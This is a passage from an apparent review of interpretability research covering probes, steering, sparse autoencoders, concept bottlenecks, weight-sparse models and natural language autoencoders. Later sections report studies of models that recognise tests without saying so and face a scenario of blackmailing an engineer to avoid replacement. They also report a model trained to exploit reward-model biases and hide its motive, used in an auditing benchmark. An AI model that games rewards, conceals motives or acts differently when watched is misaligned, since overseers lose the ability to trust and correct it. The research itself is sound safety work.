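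Their more detailed results are better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing coarse parts of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent, while random removal left it at 73 percent. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say", as one would expect if it could no longer tell parts of speech apart. With the word hidden, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

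To check whether it had removed too much, the team gave BERT the true label back and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to above 92 percent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 percent. For that property the team had removed 738 of 768 directions, which evidently held much besides grammar.

### A board inside a model of Othello

Reading and intervention agree much better in a model trained on Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of legal moves without giving it the board or the rules. A probe with a hidden layer predicted from the model's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error below 2 percent. A linear probe was wrong about one time in five.

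The team then chose a square, adjusted the vectors until the probe gave a different reading for it, and let the model continue. The model mostly predicted the moves legal on the altered board, even when no real game could lead to that board. Measured against the altered board, it made about 2.6 errors per position without the edit and about 0.1 with it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that linear probes can read the board state from a model trained to predict Othello moves if the probes are trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and on which colour is to move, and no weighted sum can combine the two. Adding a direction found by these probes to the model's internal vectors was enough to change the predicted moves.

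These edits are convincing because the altered board determines in advance exactly which moves are legal. If the label were wrong, the model's moves after the edit would be unlikely to match that list. Few concepts in ordinary language can be tested this strictly.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

For large language models, researchers usually ask whether a direction can be used to detect a concept in a text and to make the model write about it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for both tasks on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of existing SAE latents and had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each concept.

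In the detection test, each method scores unseen texts. Some of these contain a related word used in another sense. The result is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answers an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept. A judge, also a language model, gives 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$), and the overall score is

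$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero anywhere gets 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
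| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model with it. Difference in means subtracts the average vector of texts without the concept from the average vector of texts with it.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. This can happen, for example, when a vector is $(x + n,\ n)$, where $x$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated. A probe can read $x$ perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first, which gives it the direction $(1, -1)$. But when the concept gets stronger in a real text, the vector moves along $(1, 0)$, which is the direction that the difference in means finds. Steering along the probe's direction also changes $n$, which is why it can work poorly.

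SAE latents did badly on both the detection and steering tests. Choosing a latent with labelled examples instead of by its description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many descriptions were probably wrong or too narrow. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues blame the poor results partly on the descriptions, which tend to be about single tokens. The detection test may be too easy, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

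Prompting did far better than the other methods on the steering test. This matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but we can't infer from it whether the model uses a latent, because developers train these models to follow prompts and not to respond to edited vectors.

### Whether more readable SAEs steer better

If readable latents are the ones the model uses, SAEs with more readable latents should steer the model better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 SAEs trained on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE received an automated interpretability score and an AxBench steering score, based on 100 randomly chosen latents.

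They then compared the SAEs in pairs. Kendall's rank coefficient is the share of pairs in which both scores rank the same SAE higher, minus the share in which they rank different ones higher. It was 0.30, so the scores agreed in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the half expected from unrelated scores. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520 it was slightly negative, though not reliably so.

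The team suspected that most latents cannot steer at all and that these were hiding the relationship. To find the ones that can, they amplified one latent at a time and measured how the model's next-token probabilities changed. For the $k$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, they computed

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

with and without the amplification, and ranked latents by the size of the difference. They call this a measure of confidence and treat low values as confident. In fact, going from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 raises $C_2$ from 0.69 to 1.20. This doesn't affect the ranking, which ignores the sign.

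On Gemma-2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with an earlier selection method and 0.328 with the new one. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52 percent over the earlier method, but the scores it lists for the three models imply about 30 percent. The team also tested several groups of latents and kept the one that steered best, which may account for some of the gain.

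Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the latents that steer best. They base this on a coefficient of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selecting latents improved its steering. This doesn't measure how well the selected latents steer, and an SAE that steers well from the start has less room to improve. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more readable latents within one SAE steer better.

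Better labels may matter more than better SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled the latents of Gemma 2 with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent got the label "baseball" if it was active often enough in posts with that tag and seldom elsewhere. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with little effect on the output, and then kept the 50 best matches for each site.

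On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though worse than prompting. Dropping the requirement that a latent affect the output made little difference, so latents chosen mainly for how well they matched a human label tended to steer the model as the label predicts. Very sparse SAEs were not much better than less sparse ones, contrary to what Wang and colleagues found. However, the new concepts are probably easier than those in AxBench, because the labels are common topics and prompting also did better with them than with the AxBench descriptions. The comparison with LoRA uses scores published for other concepts.

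### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the model's output instead of from a dictionary of features. Working on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, they asked which words a vector tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they computed how a small change in the vector $h_\ell$ changes the final vectors at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

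$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. This method, called the Jacobian lens, gives a ranked list of words for any vector and a direction for every word in the vocabulary. When researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but "orange" topped the list in several layers.

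One experiment tested whether the model uses these concepts by swapping them. If a vector contains 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant" and other material, the swap leaves it with 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and keeps the rest. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions with an unstated middle step, it produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

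The team defined the directions by their effect on later words, so we would expect the directions to influence what the model says. An effect on reasoning is less obvious. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, typically by about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first represents the spider and then uses it to find the answer, rather than that the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, "8".

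The team also used a stricter control than a random change. They found a direction for each middle step without the lens, by averaging over prompts that imply the step. They then split this direction into a part that 25 lens directions can rebuild and a remainder. The lens part made up only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When the team held the lens part at its original value while swapping the remainder, so that later layers could not restore the concept there, the rate fell to 6 percent.

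Much of the model's processing did not depend on these directions. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the team replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in both tasks, so whether a model uses a readable concept can depend on the task.

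In other cases, the information could not be read in the lens. When the model had to continue a text with line breaks at the right width, it kept track of the line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping numbers had no effect. When someone asked for the length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

Finally, the team removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest removal hardly affected how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment or found an answer in a text. The altered model did worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translation and questions with several steps. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

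The lens has directions only for single-token words, and swaps of number words often failed. Gurnee and colleagues say the model may handle small numbers outside this set of directions, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Processing the lens misses could therefore still use concepts that people could name.

### What interventions cannot settle

An intervention may create a vector that the model would never produce. Suppose a model represents tense with two entries that are always equal, so its vectors are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Changing only the first entry of (1, 1) gives (−1, 1). Training never exposed later layers to such a vector, so the output may reveal little about how the model uses tense. In AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions under every method, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage. A random change of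 the same size shows how much damage to expect in general, but changes along some directions may do more damage than others.

If removing a property doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use the property, because other components can compensate. Imagine that two parts of a network each detect a negation and the output depends on the larger of their two values. Removing either one changes nothing, although the network relies on negation. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read it, scoring only 6 to 13 points lower than before. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers may have rebuilt the property from what was left. Holding a concept at a fixed value in all later layers, as in the experiments on Claude, prevents some of this recovery,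 but only along directions that researchers know about.

A successful intervention does not prove that the label is right, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering confirms the "ground truth" label of a latent. If a latent for American sport in general is labelled "baseball", amplifying it may well produce text about baseball, and the judge would give it the top score. Removing a property can mislead in the same way, since it also removes anything that correlates with the property. Researchers can catch some of these mistakes by predicting what should *not* change, as in the test that moved Paris to Japan, although partly random SAEs sometimes did as well on that test as trained ones. To tell "baseball" from "American sport", someone has to think of the second label and find a text for which the two labels predict different outputs.

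## Readable representations that do not rely on sparsity

A latent can be mislabeled because people name it only after training. Researchers can instead choose the names first and compute each entry of a vector to fit its name. People can read such a vector no matter how many of its entries are non-zero.

### Embeddings made of answers

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, had a language model answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about a text. Each answer becomes one entry of the text's embedding, 1 for yes and 0 for no. They call the method QA-Emb. Here are three sentences encoded with five questions:

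| Question | She ran through the rain to the old station. | Be quiet until nine. | He walked over the bridge to the market. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it describe a physical setting? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does it describe a physical action? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does it mention time? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it express a command? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it grammatically complex? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can read these vectors, but the first and third sentences share one. Five yes-or-no answers allow only 2⁵ = 32 different vectors, so a useful embedding needs more questions, and the questions must suit the task.

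The team wanted to predict brain activity in three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner. They gave GPT-4 six prompts, some asking it to draw on neuroscience and others to summarize examples from the data, and got 674 questions. A linear regression then predicted the scans from the answers to these questions about the ten most recent words. A standard selection procedure dropped questions that added little, which left 29.

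With the full method, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity averaged 0.116. This was 26 percent higher than with Eng1000, an older readable embedding whose 985 entries record how often a word occurs near other words, 5 percent higher than with BERT's dense vectors, and 7 percent lower than with the best vectors from Llama models. For one of the three people, the 29 questions alone reached 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all of Eng1000. These correlations are low, but they are averages over about 100,000 small regions, many of which presumably have little to do with language. The regression weights also made sense, since the question about physical settings had large weights in areas that neuroscientists already associate with places.

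QA-Emb did much worse at search. With 2,000 questions, its mean reciprocal rank (which is 1 if the right document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second) was 0.45. BM-25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, scored 0.77, and the two together scored 0.80.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate language model call for every question about every text. To reduce this, the team trained a small model to answer all 674 questions at once. Its answers matched the originals 88.5 percent of the time and predicted the scans almost as well.

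An entry can still be misleading if the language model answers its question incorrectly. On a set of texts from mathematics and other quantitative fields, the models answered "yes" to "Is the input about math research?" almost every time, so their accuracy was close to chance. That entry would have the same labelling problem, because it would track something like "contains numbers and notation" instead.

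*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to explain why an embedding model rates two texts as similar. It groups QA-Emb with other methods that give the embedding space a readable structure. Another question-based method starts from clusters of word embeddings and trains on pairs of texts, with "yes" as the target answer for similar pairs and "no" for dissimilar ones. According to the survey, question-based embeddings do not yet seem to match ordinary dense ones, probably because questions that suit every kind of text are hard to find. Researchers have mostly tested them against weak baselines or within one domain.

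S3BERT, a method from 2022, makes a dense embedding partly readable by dividing it into blocks, each covering one aspect of meaning. For example, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have an overall similarity of 0.76. The block for concepts raises this score, and the block for quantities lowers it. People can interpret the similarity of each block, but not the individual entries inside it.

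### A readable vector and the model it replaces

Suppose a search engine based on dense embeddings answers a query about bank loans with a page about river banks. Someone then encodes each text as its yes-or-no answers to a thousand questions and finds that both get a "yes" for "Does it mention a bank?" The shared word may explain the mistake, but the engine never computed that answer. If we replaced the engine's weights with random numbers, its results would change completely, but the question-based vectors would stay the same because they are computed without the engine. By contrast, even the sparse autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained on random networks took their input from those networks.

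The answers explain only a system that computes with them, such as the regression on brain scans, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the answers. Even then, they don't explain how a language model produced each answer from its own dense vectors. To learn about the search engine, a researcher could use the answers as labels for probes on its embeddings, but this would have all the difficulties of probing.

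Other methods in the survey work on the embedding model itself. One method splits the similarity score for two texts into contributions from pairs of words, with one word from each text, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. The exact version requires fine-tuning the model first, so it explains a slightly different model from the original.

### Models with a layer of named concepts

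Another option is to make the language model itself compute with readable entries. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a unit for each named concept, and the output depends on the input only through that layer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, turned pretrained language models into text classifiers of this kind:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, between 208 and 476 per dataset.
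2. A sentence-embedding model scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction step sets a text's score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
4. The language model and the new layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept units, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero.

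The contribution of a concept to a class is its activation times its weight, as in Templeton's classifier of film reviews. These are the accuracies in percent, with an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa model for comparison:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Concept model | Concept model without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 97.8 | 98.1 | 93.1 |
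| AG News (news topics) | 95.1 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2 | 99.3 | 98.3 |

The concept model loses almost no accuracy, but only with the correction step, which changes what the units mean. For example, a negative review might praise the acting and complain about everything else. "Superb acting" is a concept for the positive class, so step 3 sets its score to zero. The unit therefore learns something closer to "superb acting in a review that is positive overall". To reproduce such scores, the language model has to work out the review's overall sentiment before the readable layer, where nobody can see how it does so. Some of the recovered accuracy probably comes from passing that sentiment through units named for other concepts.

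Sun and colleagues also report that people rated their model's faithfulness 1.5 times as high as that of earlier methods. But the raters judged whether a unit's top texts matched its name and which of two explanations was better. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, these judgments measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The team says that its concept models match ordinary ones at generating text. The company Guide Labs has since built its own text-generating model on the same principle. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that forces every prediction through readable concepts. In June, its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language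 Models* (2026) claimed that capability and interpretability improve together as models grow. All of these are Guide Labs' own results.

A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no effect on its decisions. If every prediction passes through the module, some of its units must affect the output. But a unit can affect the output through information that its name doesn't cover, as the acting example shows. Testing for this would require changing a unit and checking that nothing outside the named concept changes.

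### Weights that are mostly zero

A concept bottleneck makes one layer readable, but not the layers before it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the whole computation readable. Gao cited these OpenAI models in defence of complete understanding. After every training step, the team set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, eventually leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. This makes the model's connections sparse, not its representation of a given text, although the team also kept only one in four activations at each point where a layer reads or writes. Because each neuron has few connections, the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

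The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on its task.

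One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. Suppose the mark gets an attention score of 5 and four other tokens get 0. Softmax then gives the mark a weight of

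$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4} \approx 0.97.$$

If the mark was single, with a value of −1, the head outputs about −0.97, and the model closes the string with a single mark. This describes the computation as well as what the activations encode.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold.

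- A flat list with 1 open bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.10, so the model correctly closes one bracket.
- A nested list with 2 in 10 has an average of 0.20, so it correctly closes two.
- A nested list with 2 in 100 has an average of 0.02, so it should wrongly close one.
- A flat list after a comment that contains a stray open bracket, with 2 in 12, has an average of 0.17, so it should wrongly close two.

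The researchers predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the model made them. Very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Few other studies of representations have predicted failures on new kinds of input so directly.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. They have not been able to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those of the bracket circuit have 283, plus another 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation. The team doubts that anyone could trace the bracket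 circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

To learn about existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-type channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary.

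### Text as the code

QA-Emb is readable because its entries are answers to questions in ordinary language, but its vectors don't come from the model that people want to explain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from the model's own activations and use ordinary language as the code. The layout is that of an autoencoder, with two language models in place of the encoder and decoder. The *verbalizer* receives an activation where it would normally receive a token's embedding, and writes a description. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces a vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. Training minimizes

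$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(t)\|^2\right], \qquad t \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where $h$ is the activation, AV is the verbalizer, $t$ is the text it writes and AR is the reconstructor.

The reconstructor can be trained by backpropagating its errors, but the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning because its choice of words is discrete. For one activation, the verbalizer might write four descriptions from which the reconstructor rebuilds the vector with errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. Training then makes the third description more likely and the first less likely.

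Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first because they had never received an activation as input. The team therefore began with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and guessed which features a language model would use to continue each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. This training gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and the reinforcement stage raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

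A description can be close to 500 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it could in principle hold over 8,000 bits, far more than the sparse codes discussed earlier. That leaves plenty of room for a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for one, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

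They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description, with "mouse" replacing "rabbit", and rebuilt a vector from both the original and the edited description. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation, and the model's line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

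In another test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change did. This test is better evidence than the poem, because the edited words do not name the answer. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

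### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Models that recognize a test may behave better in it than they would elsewhere, as in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but a model may represent that it is being tested without writing it down. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In a run where it declined and did not mention testing, a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

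Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured test awareness by sampling 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and describing the activations there. They counted a response as test-aware if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16 percent of responses were test-aware in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned testing. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

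The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough. If one description in a thousand mentioned testing for no good reason, independently of the others, the rule would flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of all responses. The team found two flagged cases among 50 programming sessions by Anthropic's staff, both of which were conversations about designing tests, and took this 4 percent as a rough noise level. Ten of the 16 tests were above 5 percent, and in seven of these ten the model never mentioned testing.

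Nobody can check the model's "true" belief, so the team changed conditions that ought to affect it. Adding a direction for "being tested" to the activations raised the measure in all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were within the noise. This is good evidence that the measure is related to something the model represents about tests, but the verbalizer may partly be describing the text. The grader counts phrases such as "consistent with swebench task format", which could come from an activation that encodes the format of the problem without an inference about being watched.

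The method also misses cases of test awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected this awareness less often than the model expressed it in words, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response of thousands. The team recommends using the measure to compare conditions, not as the probability that the model thinks it is being tested.

### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an auditor find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. They had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6,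 could question the target and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the target knew its habits exploited known biases of reward models.

Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

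The descriptions helped, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six attempts and did not find significantly more of the individual habits with them. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions of a later layer did not mention reward models. The team had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it, but this change could favour the new tool.

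### Why false sentences can give a good reconstruction

The loss has the same kind of freedom as the rotation of a vector. Let $\pi$ be any reversible way of replacing one text with another, such as exchanging "dog" and "cat" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to its descriptions and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$\mathrm{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(\mathrm{AV}(h)))\big) = \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)).$$

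If the verbalizer swapped the words "dog" and "cat" in its descriptions and the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap, the reconstruction would be unchanged. The reconstruction loss would therefore be the same as for the true descriptions. If training produces true descriptions, this is because of the warm start and a penalty on large changes in the verbalizer's choice of words.

Even without a systematic exchange, a false detail may add very little to the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is (2, 0.3), where the first entry tracks Korean history and the second tracks which king the text mentions. A description with the right theme and the wrong king might give (2, −0.3). The squared error is then 0.36, about 9 percent of the activation's squared length of 4.09. Leaving the king out would reduce the error to 0.09, so training should discourage wrong names. But if the reconstructor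 learns to ignore names, they no longer affect the error, and training stops discouraging wrong ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this pattern. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited a particular source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were related to the text in some way. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while explained variance rose.

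*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, tested the role of the warm start using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers gave one autoencoder the usual warm start and trained another from guesses that they had asked Claude to make implausible. After the reinforcement stage, the first had an explained variance of 0.70 and the second 0.68, but a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found 7.6 percent of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and only 0.7 percent of the second's. The first autoencoder's figure had been 21 percent after the warm start, so further training made its claims less plausible.

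This may be partly because a few true words account for most of the explained variance. Even the implausible guesses usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, explained variance still reached 0.67.

These results come from a small model and a small amount of training data. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the post reports that 64 percent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent for named people and things and 24 percent for details, although the autoencoder's explained variance was only 0.61. The researchers also avoid calling implausible claims false. If the text is a baking recipe and the description mentions dogs, the model is unlikely to be representing dogs, but it could be.

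In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announce tools for trying the method on two open models. They call made-up claims in the descriptions a significant shortcoming and ask other researchers for tests of the descriptions that are hard to game. Anthropic's team reads the descriptions for themes, gives more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and looks for confirmation from other methods. Recurring claims were more often true, but the team could establish this only for claims about the text, which it could check directly.

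Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, because the verbalizer is a language model and can draw its own conclusions from an activation. Nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, and a description of one activation does not reveal the algorithm that produced it. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and audits often involve longer transcripts.

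## Whether reading representations helps people detect, debug and audit

People usually read a model's activations for a practical purpose, such as catching users with harmful intentions, finding out why a classifier fails, or learning whether training has given a model an unwanted motive. Other methods can do these jobs without readable representations, so the usefulness of reading activations depends on how well it works compared with those methods.

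### Harmful intent in prompts

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemma 2 9B for help with something harmful, in an experiment that led their team to give SAEs a lower priority. They cared most about how well the probes worked on prompts unlike those in the training set. A dense probe can use every entry of a vector, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training prompts. The team expected a probe limited to a few readable latents to pick up fewer of these patterns and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

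The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. The team wrapped some harmful requests in text meant to get around the model's safety training, and made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only for a word count. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with harm, whether or not the model complied. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and used wrappers and harmless transformations that were not in the training set.

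The team scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A dense linear probe on layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training set and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes with five or more latents came close to the dense probe, and with about 20 they fitted the training set, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. The team had predicted the opposite. Finetuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

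To check whether the SAEs were losing relevant information, the team also trained dense probes on the rebuilt vectors. The table gives the drop in AUC compared with a probe on the original vectors:

| SAE | Training set | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

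On vectors rebuilt by the released SAE, the probe ranks about one in twenty out-of-distribution pairs wrongly, compared with one in a thousand on the original vectors. It does almost as well as before on familiar prompts, and a small example suggests why. Suppose a vector has one entry for harmful intent and another for blunt tone, and that in the training set every harmful prompt is blunt and no harmless prompt is. If the SAE loses the entry for intent, a probe on the rebuilt vectors can still classify every training prompt by its tone, but it will misclassify a harmful request that is phrased politely.

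### Rival explanations for the result

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and guess that several of them are true. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a muddled form. It may lack some of the relevant directions. Or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real signal, so that limiting a probe to a few latents does not exclude them.

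Better training could fix muddled or missing concepts. If harmful intent is spread over many concepts, better training will not make it readable from a few latents, though a dense probe can still add up many small contributions. The team would find it surprising for a dense probe to generalize so well if the concept were merely vague. If accidental patterns are the problem, people could read the latents' descriptions and drop the irrelevant latents.

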